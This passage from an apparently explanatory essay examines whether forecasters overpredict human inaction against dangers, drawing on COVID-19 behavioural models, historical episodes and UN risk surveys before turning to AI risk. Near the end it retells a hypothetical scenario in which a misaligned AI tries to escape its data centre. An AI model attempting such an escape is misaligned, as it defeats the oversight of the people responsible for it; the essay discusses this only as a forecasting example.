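Martin's examples had either proved too gloomy or looked likely to.

| Who | What they expected | What had happened by June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, 1 March | 190–760 million deaths, with half the world infected | The forecasting company Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1% |
| Robin Hanson, an economist, 19 March (as Martin read him) | Most governments could not suppress the virus without closely copying China | New Zealand, Germany and others had suppressed it, at least at first, with only some of China's measures |
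| Behavioural scientists advising the British government | The public would not obey a strict lockdown well enough | Compliance was "higher than expected" |
| British government modellers | London would run out of intensive-care beds | It did not |

The last three forecasts failed. The British advisers' mistake is the closest to the one Schubert described, because it concerned only how people would behave. They were nearly certain that the public would not comply, and Martin gives this as one reason Britain delayed its lockdown. Tara Kirk Sell, a health-security researcher, had similar doubts about the United States. She later said she was surprised that stay-at-home orders were possible there and seemed to work.

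Dai's forecast was too high partly because it overestimated how dangerous the virus was. A commenter in *What will be the big picture implications of the coronavirus* explained such numbers by assuming that about half the world would catch the virus, 10–20% of those people would need a hospital, and most of them would die because the hospitals would be full. But far fewer people needed a hospital. In a follow-up, Martin divided the 131,412 patients admitted in Britain by late July by an estimated 5.75 million infections, which gives 2.3%. At that rate, if half the world caught the virus and everyone who needed a hospital died, the toll would be about 87 million, less than half of Dai's lower figure, even if nobody changed their behaviour. This part of the error is therefore not evidence of sleepwalk bias. The other part concerns the share of people infected, which does depend on behaviour.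 In Britain it was about 9% by late July, though the epidemic was not over.

Since Martin went looking for forecasts that were too pessimistic, his examples can't show that forecasters were too pessimistic on average. He notes that Metaculus users and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. Schubert, commenting on the post, quoted an economist friend who had predicted on 9 March that most rich countries would not see "that much mortality", but only because of drastic measures. This forecast allowed for a response, but it is hard to score because "that much" is not a specific number of deaths.

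Harvard Pop Center's *How accurately have prediction models forecast cases and deaths during previous epidemics?* (2020) reports on a review which found that most forecasting studies of an earlier Ebola epidemic overestimated cases and deaths. Other people made the opposite mistake about COVID-19 and expected no disaster. In *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a contributor recalled that these people had no model at all, although pandemics are a regular part of human history.

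### A strong reaction without a plan

Martin had missed what he calls the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, a name taken from the Discworld novel *The Last Hero* and Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". Most governments and individuals, he argues, have a dependable short-term aversion to danger. It is stronger than many forecasters suspected, but it doesn't last once the threat stops being imminent, and it doesn't make anyone plan ahead. He thinks forecasters correctly expected poor preparation and slow, incoherent policies but were wrong about what people would do once the danger was obvious. He treats MacAskill's argument about what people would pay to survive as an earlier version of the same idea.

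His main evidence is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. This R is unrelated to the response function R(p). Infections grow if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. R₀ is the value of R before anyone becomes immune or changes their behaviour, and Martin put it at 3 to 4 for this virus. By his account, R fell to 0.4 in Wuhan and to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe during the lockdowns. In the United States, which had no coordinated national response, it stayed near 1.

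A difference in R as small as that between 0.7 and 1 can decide whether an epidemic ends. Suppose R₀ is 3 and the benchmark is to bring R down to 0.7. A country that gets R down to 1 has achieved 2.0 points of the 2.3-point reduction, so its inaction is only 0.13. After ten rounds of infection, a country at 0.7 has about 3% as many new infections as it started with, while a country at 1 still has as many as it started with. A small error in predicting inaction can therefore make a forecaster wrong about whether the epidemic ends.

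Martin thinks R stayed near 1 because people followed the news, staying indoors out of fear when cases rose and going out again when cases fell. The blog Slate Star Codex had raised this possibility earlier. Martin later reported that R in the United States had reached 1 for the third time, which he took to be one complete cycle.

Governments did not cause all of this. Martin notes that foot traffic fell sharply before lockdowns began, and also in places that never had one. He also cites an Imperial College London estimate that European lockdowns had saved three million lives compared with an unmitigated epidemic, but if many people would have stayed at home anyway, voluntary caution saved some of those lives. An article he quotes about Sweden argues that the realistic alternative to a lockdown was a slow and deadly spread, because people would not have carried on as usual.

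### When people respond to deaths

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added this kind of feedback to a standard epidemic model. Let d be the number of daily deaths per million people. While nearly everyone is still susceptible,

R = R₀ / [1 + (d/c)^k],

where c is the death rate at which people's caution has halved transmission, and k determines how sharply they respond around that point. Deaths stop rising when R reaches 1, which happens at about

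d = c × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k).

Suppose R₀ is 3, c is 2 and k is 1, so that R = 3/(1 + 0.5d), where d is daily deaths per million. When d is 1, R is 2 and the epidemic grows. When d is 10, R is 0.5 and the epidemic shrinks. Infections level off at d = 4, where R is 1.

Four deaths per million a day is 1,460 per million in a year. If the virus kills 1% of the people it infects, about 15% of the population will have caught it by then. If nobody changed their behaviour, the same virus would infect about 94% of people and kill 9,400 per million. People's reactions prevent the worst outcome in this example, but they don't end the epidemic, because people relax whenever deaths fall below the level that frightens them. Weitz and colleagues noted that death rates in the United States had peaked below what an unhindered epidemic could have caused, but COVID-19 had already killed more than 200,000 people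 there.

The feedback also changes the answer to Martin's question of what would have happened if R₀ had been different. He writes that if R₀ had been between 1.5 and 2, the same response would have suppressed the virus completely, despite the late start. If R₀ had been 8, he thinks the response would clearly have been inadequate. Both conclusions again treat behaviour as fixed, because they assume that people would have done as much against a different virus. The table compares that assumption with the invented feedback rule.

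| R₀ | R if people always cut transmission by two-thirds | Daily deaths per million at which infections level off, if people respond to deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 14 |

With a fixed response, the two less contagious viruses die out and the most contagious one spreads rapidly. With feedback, people do less about a less contagious virus, so it lingers, and more about a highly contagious one. Martin may still be right about an R₀ of 8, because there is a limit to how much people can reduce transmission. They would have to cut it by 87.5% to hold R at 1. Wuhan achieved a cut of about that size, and by Martin's account the authorities there forcibly isolated cases and welded some people into their flats.

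### How well the feedback explains the epidemic

Before the pandemic, Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2019), in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, warned against predicting an epidemic's final size from its early speed. They simulated outbreaks with and without behaviour change. Infections spread at nearly the same speed at first, but far fewer people eventually caught the disease when people reduced their contacts as cases rose. When Eksin and colleagues repeatedly updated a standard model without behaviour change using new data from a simulated outbreak, its predictions stayed poor, while a model that included behaviour change recovered from its early errors.

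Professional forecasters also projected COVID-19 trends without asking how people would react to them. UConn Today's *Human Behavior is Key to Building a Better Long-term COVID Forecast* reports that some models on a hub run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, included behaviour, but few of those allowed it to change as the disease progressed. Including behaviour raises a further complication. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* points out that people may also react to the forecast, which would then have to be self-consistent in the sense explained earlier.

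*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) measured the error from leaving behaviour out of epidemic models. It fitted four models to daily deaths in 19 American states and Washington, D.C., from March to July 2020. One model kept transmission constant, and three let it fall as deaths rose. Each of these three fitted the data better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. In every place, the constant model gave a lower R₀ than the behavioural model that fitted best overall, with a median difference of 1.26. It also gave a larger final share of people infected, by a median of three percentage points. A model that ignores people's caution has to account for the slower spread with a less contagious virus, and then only immunity can stop the epidemic.

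Three points is a small error, but Pant and colleagues fitted their models to the whole first wave, after people had reacted. Someone forecasting in early March did not have that data and could have made a much larger error. The researchers also excluded places where deaths stayed high after the peak, because they wanted waves with a clear rise and fall. Their main results therefore leave out the plateaus that the feedback model predicts.

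Ignoring behaviour can also make a forecast too optimistic. Early forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which influenced American policy, assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. Weitz and colleagues found that deaths fell much more slowly, and in many states they later rose again. Forecasters who account for people becoming careful when frightened, but not for their relaxing once reassured, will expect the danger to pass sooner than it does.

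The simple feedback model also failed one of its tests. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths in 17 American states with Google's records of people's movements. In most of these states, people began moving around more before deaths peaked, but the model implies they should have stayed cautious until deaths were falling. The researchers reproduced the pattern by assuming that people tired of staying at home but kept up other precautions, such as masks. They offer this as a proof of concept. People may instead have been watching case numbers, which can fall while deaths are still rising. But *Heterogeneous risk tolerance, in-groups, and epidemic waves* describes fatigue with precautions in later waves as particularly well documented since COVID-19. If fatigue is the explanation, the reaction that Martin describes can weaken while the threat is still growing.

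It is also hard to tell how much people changed their behavior. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three models on the first wave in nine places, from London to Jakarta. The first estimated people's contacts from Google's mobility data. The second moved people into and out of a cautious group. The third reduced transmission directly as reported deaths rose, much as in the invented example. With a penalty for complexity, the first model did best in five places and the second in four. The third did best in none, so the invented formula is better for understanding the feedback than for forecasting a real epidemic.

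In Santiago de Chile, the model based on Google's data gave an R₀ of 4.2, while the other two gave values below 1.9. The same deaths could have come from a very contagious virus that people fought hard or from a much less contagious one that they did little about. This matters for scoring forecasts of inaction, because a researcher who doesn't know the unmitigated risk can't work out from the death toll how much people reduced it. The three models also don't separate voluntary caution from obedience to official orders.

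### The price of a late response

People who respond to deaths are responding to infections that happened weeks earlier. In the simulations by Weitz and colleagues, hospital stays before death averaged 7 to 28 days, and longer stays produced larger swings in daily deaths. Officials also need time to count the deaths, agree on what to do and persuade the public to do it. These delays add to the response lag, the time between a change in the danger and when action against it takes effect.

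If the danger doubles every T days and the response lag is L days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before the response has any effect. With a doubling time of three days and a lag of 14 days, the factor is 2^(14/3), or about 25. A government that acts when there are four daily deaths per million will see about 100 before its measures begin to work. With a lag of seven days it would see 20, so the extra week makes the peak five times as high.

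Experts may have lengthened the lag by trying to keep people calm. Martin recalls that even those who gave warnings in February and March often toned them down, apparently to avoid causing panic. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host, thought the result was much worse than if the public had panicked in January. When people hide their worry, opinion can change suddenly, as in Elster's example of the dissenters. Martin expects future disasters to produce similar jumps from indifference to alarm, possibly without any new information.

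Preparation is valuable largely because it shortens the lag. When a danger grows exponentially, the benefit of foresight multiplies, whereas Martin describes foresight as adding to the effect of people's spontaneous reactions. If stockpiled tests and a rehearsed plan reduced the lag from 14 days to five, the danger would grow about threefold instead of 25-fold before the response took effect. In the example above, deaths would peak at about 13 per million a day instead of 100, even though the government acted on the same signal and took the same measures.

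But Martin thinks governments did worst at preparation. SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, were warnings, but he thinks people did not learn from them. Even after the larger shock of COVID-19, Shulman and Thornley still thought the United States was passing up worthwhile measures against the next pandemic. Reactive feedback doesn't help fund such measures, because they have to be paid for when few people are dying. If public interest in pandemics fades as quickly as demand for flood insurance did in Gallagher's study, most of that interest will be gone by about 2029.

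### Dangers that leave time to react

A reaction like the one to COVID-19 can prevent a catastrophe only if people notice the danger early enough that it won't grow too large before their measures take effect. If a disease killed everyone it infected and deaths doubled every three days, deaths would take about 20 doublings, or 60 days, to go from one per million to the whole population. People who reacted at one death per million could still save nearly everyone if their measures worked within 14 days. But if the disease spread unnoticed for two months before it killed anyone, almost everybody would already have it by the time deaths reached one per million.

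How much a danger grows after people decide to act depends on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time, so slow dangers are not automatically safer. A problem that doubles every ten years but takes 47 years to bring under control also grows about 25-fold in that time. Schubert's condition about speed is easy to misread, because a forecaster who sees a danger developing over decades still has to ask how long the remedy takes.

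Feedback also requires a series of smaller harms that people can see. Martin points out that modern populations, unlike earlier ones, can follow an epidemic almost from day to day, and that the effect fails if people cannot find out how dangerous things currently are. He suggests that the effect may be stronger in countries where people trust one another and can agree on the facts. He names Japan, Denmark and Sweden as places that did better than their governments' measures would suggest, but this was an impression from June 2020, not a controlled comparison.

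Martin tentatively extends the effect to nuclear war, citing an argument by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk. If a war at the height of the Cold War would have killed everyone, most surviving observers should live in histories that never came close to one, so they should see few near misses from those years. The record is roughly the opposite, which Sandberg finds mildly reassuring. Martin infers that people tend to step in at the last moment. Even if they do, this process differs from the one that held R near 1, because a nuclear war would not give the public weeks of slowly rising deaths to react to.

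Martin imagines an AI crisis that develops over a couple of years. Most people ignore the early warnings and smaller accidents, and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then everyone suddenly becomes frightened and governments restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. He also doubts that a danger with no precedent would frighten people as reliably as a disease does. One commenter on the post expected such restrictions to last a few years at most, because developers would find more efficient methods that made the restrictions useless.

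Another commenter thought the reaction to COVID-19 depended on self-interest happening to coincide with the public interest. Staying at home protected the people who did it as well as others, so nobody had to make a sacrifice for strangers or wait for others to cooperate. That would explain why individuals reacted strongly in March while most governments had done little in January and February, when acting meant paying for measures whose benefits were not yet visible. A laboratory doesn't protect itself in the same way by giving up dangerous experiments, so fear of an engineered pathogen would make people safer only if it led to an agreement.

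## How predicted inaction compares with past episodes

COVID-19 alone can't show whether forecasters usually expect too much inaction. A researcher could test both of Schubert's claims by comparing records of predicted and actual inaction for enough past dangers.

### Average error and calibration slope

Take five invented episodes, with inaction measured from 0 to 1 against a benchmark, as before.

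| Episode | Predicted inaction | Observed inaction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

The forecasters predicted 0.20 too much inaction on average, as Schubert's first claim would suggest. But they predicted too little for B and E, the two worst episodes.

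His second claim is that predictions differ too little from one risk to another. These predictions range from 0.6 to 0.8, while the outcomes range from 0.1 to 0.9. As explained earlier, even good forecasts vary less than outcomes. Suppose another forecaster had predicted 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. Her predictions would also vary less than the outcomes, but her average error would be zero, and when she predicted 0.1 more inaction, 0.1 more would occur on average.

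The calibration slope measures this last property. It is the amount by which observed inaction changes, on average, when predicted inaction changes by one unit:

slope = Σ(p − p̄)(o − ō) / Σ(p − p̄)²,

where p is predicted inaction, o is observed inaction, and p̄ and ō are their averages. In the table, only C and D have predictions that differ from the average. C is 0.1 above it, and its outcome is exactly average. D is 0.1 below it, and its outcome is 0.4 below average. The slope is therefore (0 + 0.04)/0.02, or 2. The forecasters were right to expect more inaction in C than in D, but the real difference was twice as large as they thought. A slope above 1 is the sign of too little differentiation, and a slope below 1 is the sign of too much.

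The slope can't detect every case where forecasters fail to distinguish between episodes. The forecasters gave A, B and E the same 0.7, but the outcomes were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Stretching the predictions would leave those three equal. If the forecasters knew that B and E were quarrels between hostile powers and A was not, they ignored a useful clue. A fuller test would therefore also check whether forecasters' errors are related to Schubert's five conditions.

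Five episodes are far too few for either test. If real episodes scattered as widely as these, a researcher would need about 11 to distinguish an average error of 0.20 from zero, and about 140 to distinguish a slope of 2 from a slope of 1, using the common standard of two standard errors. Vague records can also distort the slope. If half the variation in the recorded predictions came from researchers misreading old speeches, a true slope of 2 would look like a slope of 1.

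### Seven dangers

Nobody has 140 scored episodes, and the debate usually relies on a handful of famous ones. These still help show where the five conditions work and where they don't.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. They have since tightened the treaty several times and phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

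Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than 60%. People disagree about whether climate change counts as a disaster that has happened. One commenter under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* counted it as one, and another asked whether the disaster had really happened. Someone replied that it was under way, citing dying coral reefs and emptying aquifers under the Great Plains, but the sceptic repeated the question.

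Y2K is one of the few past episodes with a numerical forecast. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance that the bug would cause a global recession at 70%. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Yardeni's forecast took the expected repairs into account, so the outcome counts against him, but he may have underestimated the repairs, overestimated the damage the remaining bugs would do, or both.

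The accuracy of an inaction forecast can depend heavily on the benchmark, even for the same agency and the same kind of danger. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and NASA did so two or three years late. In 2005 Congress asked for 90% of those wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. By then astronomers had found about 40%, so inaction, measured as the unmet share of the target, was 1 − 40/90, or 0.56. A forecast of 0.5 would have been much too pessimistic for the first target and about right for the second.

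The famous failed predictions about nuclear arms were conditional warnings. In 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 "unless we are successful" in negotiations. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, and there are nine nuclear powers today. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow had said that some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years if countries failed to restrain the arms race. Neither man said how likely he thought restraint was. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, which is still enough for a catastrophe.

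In 1914 the error probably went the other way. Archduke Franz Ferdinand was shot on 28 June, but bond prices in London barely moved until the last week of July, as if investors expected diplomats to settle the matter. That calm is better evidence of "anti-sleepwalk bias" than the fact that war broke out. Investors had some reason for confidence, because crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and in the Balkans in 1912 and 1913, had all ended without a general war.

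A forecaster could have overestimated how much the authorities would do before the 2008 financial crash and underestimated how much they would do after it. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the trouble in risky American mortgages seemed likely to be contained, and regulators did little to prepare. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, many people feared a second Great Depression, but Congress approved a $700 billion rescue within three weeks and central banks lent huge sums. American unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in the 1930s.

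The table applies Schubert's conditions to each danger as it looked at the time.

| Danger | Conditions present | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Hard to observe until 1985; free-riding | Nearly complete |
| Climate change | Low salience; free-riding | Partial and late |
| Y2K | None clearly | Large, before a fixed deadline |
| Asteroids | Low salience; free-riding | Nearly complete for large ones, under half for smaller ones by the deadline |
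| Nuclear arms | Speed; conflict | Slower spread, smaller arsenals, no abolition |
| First World War | Conflict | Diplomacy failed |
| Financial crisis | Hard to observe | Little preparation, strong rescue |

The conditions fit Y2K, climate change, the First World War and the financial crisis fairly well. But Schubert used all four as examples in his post, so they can't also serve as a test of the conditions.

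Ozone depletion is the hardest case to reconcile with predictions of inaction. Before 1985 the danger was an invisible gas damaging an invisible layer, and every country could have gained by letting others give up the chemicals. Ozone depletion meets as many of the conditions for inaction as climate change does, yet the responses were very different. Only a few companies made chlorofluorocarbons, substitutes proved cheap, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Fossil fuels, by contrast, powered nearly the whole economy.

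Schubert's list omits the cost of the remedy. His fifth condition covers only unexpected technical difficulty, so it leaves out problems that everybody expected to be hard. Cost would also help explain the asteroid surveys, since finding the largest asteroids took only a few telescopes and a small budget.

His fourth condition applies when conflict or free-riding is "hard to overcome", but a forecaster may learn how hard it was only after seeing whether people overcame it. The great powers were in conflict during the Moroccan crises as well as in 1914. To predict the different outcomes of 1911 and 1914, a forecaster would have needed to measure the conflict beforehand, perhaps by the firmness of alliances or the speed of mobilisation plans.

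### Samples wider than the famous cases

The European Environment Agency's first volume on neglected hazards, from 2001, collected case studies from various fields. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came, and when regulators acted or failed to act. These are good questions for measuring inaction, but the collection can't show how often people ignore early warnings because it includes only cases in which they did.

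The editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a second volume published in 2013. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a false alarm as real only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

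Only four of the 88 passed:

- the US Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have more corn planted, because it expected a crop disease to return
- the American decision in 1977 to require a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, though two of the sceptical books had dismissed it. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest were mostly scares that led to no regulation, cases in which critics had considered only one of several harms, and cases in which removing one risk would have created another.

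Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms in 88 cases, which weakens the objection that most averted disasters were never real. The ratio overstates how much, because their definition puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm. If every unsettled case proved harmless and regulators had acted in all of them, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to nearly 40%. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers, but they had no list of neglected dangers gathered in the same way, so they couldn't calculate a ratio between the two.

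Scares that led to no regulation show that a high inaction score can reflect a correct decision. A small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies then found no link. If the benchmark is withdrawing the vaccine, inaction was 1.0, even though the agencies were right. A researcher testing for sleepwalk bias has to exclude such cases or choose a benchmark that suits the evidence, such as conducting the large studies.

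Swine flu is the most informative of the four false alarms. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919, and as far as officials knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate all of the roughly 200 million Americans, at a cost of $135 million.

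One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Some of his colleagues reportedly considered this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. In 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before huge outbreaks began.

The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths. Only 40 million people had received the vaccine, so inaction against Ford's benchmark was 0.8. Yet officials had acted on twelve cases, without the mounting deaths that frightened people in 2020. Anyone who assumes that governments respond only to visible harm would have predicted this episode badly.

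It is also one of the few episodes in which the feared disaster didn't occur and the role of prevention is easy to judge. Four-fifths of the population was unvaccinated, so the vaccination campaign can't plausibly explain why there was no epidemic.

Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already picked out. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, came much closer to a random sample. To find out whether Europe or the United States was more cautious, they collected every list of risks they could find in 252 sources, mostly academic, which gave them 11,992 entries. They removed risks that belonged to other regions or that no one could regulate (such as a friend not appreciating a gift) and merged duplicates, which left 2,878. They then drew 100 of these at random.

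Two researchers scored each of the 100 risks for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the two were equal or they couldn't tell. The average score over the whole period was very close to zero. For 33 risks there was no difference in any year, although the researchers had found no information about regulation for 12 of these. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14.

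The political scientist David Vogel had reached a different result by studying famous cases. He argued that the United States was more cautious than Europe until about 1990 and that Europe has been more cautious since. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, report that only 5% of the random sample followed that pattern, a figure for which they also cite a 2009 paper by Swedlow and the same co-authors. They blame the disagreement on how Vogel chose his cases. Genetically modified food and climate change suggest a cautious Europe, but mad cow disease, smoking and terrorism suggest a cautious America. If a few prominent cases could mislead scholars about which government was stricter, they could easily mislead people about whether forecasters expect too much inaction.

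However, the sample can't test Schubert's claims directly. The scores compare two governments with each other, so a risk that both ignored gets the same zero as one that both handled perfectly. Hammitt and colleagues did not measure whether anyone obeyed the rules or whether the rules worked. They also did not record when people first learned of each risk, so nobody can calculate the delay between warning and action from their data. Each risk counts equally, no matter how deadly it is. And because the risks came from published lists, the sample leaves out dangers nobody had noticed.

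It still gives some support to Schubert's advice to study each risk separately. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had earlier concluded that differences in precaution depended more on the particular risk than on broad differences between the two regulatory systems, so a forecaster can apparently learn more from which danger a society faces than from how cautious it is in general.

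The most recent comparison across many risks, the first Global Risk Report (United Nations, 2024), is based on opinions about preparedness. UN staff reviewed over 40 earlier reports, assessed more than 100 risks and kept 28. More than 1,100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 136 countries then rated how well international institutions could identify each risk, reduce it and limit the damage.

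The average scores for the 28 risks ranged only from 3.6, for an event in space, to 4.8, for inaction on climate change. This narrow range may reflect the lack of differentiation that Schubert suspected, but averaging the answers of 1,100 people who disagree would also narrow the range, even if each person distinguished sharply between risks. There is no later measure of how institutions performed, so the slope relating the scores to performance can't be calculated.

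The respondents thought institutions were better at identifying risks than at acting on them. Across all risks, they gave identification an average score of 4.7, and reduction and mitigation 4.1 each. As obstacles, they cited weak coordination, lack of political consensus and lack of trust 3,982 times, and wrong priorities and poor information 1,694 times. If they are right, Schubert's fourth condition deserves more weight than his second and third. But many respondents work in or near the institutions they were judging, and they may notice a failed negotiation more easily than a danger that nobody put on the agenda.

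The second edition came out in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that respondents again rated institutions better at detecting risks than at reducing them, and that 86% called funding for prevention inadequate. They considered institutions least ready for technological threats. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that, among 28 risks, AI and other frontier technologies ranked 24th for preparedness, a breakdown of cybersecurity ranked 26th, and disasters from geoengineering ranked 27th.

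According to the United Nations, the perceived importance of pandemics and other biological risks fell more than that of any other risk. In 2024 they were among the top ten concerns in several regions, but allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* reports that they are no longer in the top ten anywhere. This is roughly what Gallagher's work on flood insurance would predict six years after COVID-19, though part of the fall in rank may be due to people worrying more about war.

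Researchers could check one of the new survey's expectations in 2027. In spring 2026, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a significant share.

### What blocks a verdict

Even if researchers collected and scored hundreds of old warnings, they might find a bias where none existed, because people who expect others to deal with a danger have little reason to warn about it. For example, if ten experts estimate how much inaction there will be, their errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1 and unbiased as a group, and only the most pessimistic expert writes a book, such books will overstate inaction by about 0.15 on average.

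The comparison also depends on which episodes people remember. Suppose forecasters predict an inaction level of 0.5 for every danger, and the actual level turns out to be 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the rest. Someone who collects failed prophecies of doom will find that the predictions were 0.3 too high, while someone who collects disasters that nobody stopped will find that they were 0.3 too low. Schubert's examples resemble the first collection, and his commenters' resemble the second.

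Old forecasts also seldom include a probability of action. Kennedy gave none, and the conditional predictions that *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends would not supply one by themselves. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.40 without a programme and 0.05 with it has not said whether she expects the programme to run. Readers also need her estimate of the overall risk. If it is 0.19, for example, they can work out that she thinks the programme is 60% likely to run. Hardly any historical forecasters gave all three numbers.

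Researchers can sometimes estimate investors' expectations from prices, such as bond prices in 1914. But a calm market may mean either that investors expect someone to act or that they haven't noticed the danger, and only the first is a prediction about action.

The outcomes are also disputed, especially when a disaster does not happen. Sceptics about Y2K point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. They argue that these countries would have suffered more if the bug had been as dangerous as people feared. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on computers and benefited when American companies fixed software they sold worldwide. Both arguments are reasonable, but Yardeni is an example of sleepwalk bias only if the defenders are right.

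Extinction biases the historical record in a way that better archives can't fix. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds that each face one deadly danger, people act and survive in 500. In the other 500 they do nothing, and 80% of those worlds die out. Historians remain in 600 worlds, and people acted in 500 of those. The historians would conclude that people act against such a danger five times in six, when the true rate is one in two. Anyone who cites the absence of a nuclear war as evidence that people step in at the last moment has to allow for this bias.

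The distortion is much smaller for dangers that leave most people alive whether or not anyone acts, such as a world war or a banking collapse, because many survivors can record what went wrong. But a forecaster who relies on such cases has to assume that people facing extinction would behave much like people facing a bank failure or a thinning ozone layer, and no surviving record can show whether they would.

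## How AI risk is testing the same expectation

Past dangers make poor tests of Schubert's claims because forecasters seldom said how much action they expected. People who write about AI risk have repeatedly said how much they expect, with dates and sometimes with probabilities. Nobody knows yet whether the disaster they fear will happen, so a researcher can check only their predictions about the response, and only up to December 2026.

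### Smoke without an alarm

The best-known pessimistic argument, Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. If each student had responded independently at the 75% rate, all three would have done nothing only about 2% of the time.

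Yudkowsky blames inaction on the fear of looking foolish, which also kept Elster's students from asking for help. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that progress towards AGI will produce warning signs but no clear alarm, because experts will always be able to dispute what a given advance means. When a computer first does something that seemed to need general intelligence, people often learn that the task was easier than they had thought, as they did with chess. The people closest to a breakthrough can also misjudge it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction,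 three years before he oversaw one.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts who call AGI distant have worked out their reasons. At one conference he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. Only two answered, both tentatively. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked about occupations put a 50% chance of full automation 121 years away, while those asked about tasks put it 44 years away. A commenter offered the less damning explanation that the researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.

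One of the argument's two claims could be true without the other. People may never agree that AGI is near but still come to think it respectable to act. Another commenter noted that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could similarly decide in advance what to do when an AI system passes some test, even if the choice of test is somewhat arbitrary.

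### Incidents that change little

Smaller disasters might persuade people where technical progress does not, but they fail to in the story Marius Hobbhahn tells in *The next decades might be wild* (2022). Before 2030, officials are so busy with scams, hacking, discrimination and lawsuits that they cannot pass any foundational law. Misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with people's) rarely reaches the agenda because voters don't care about it. Later, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and an AI tries to escape from its data centre. The public forgets each incident within days, as it would an oil spill.

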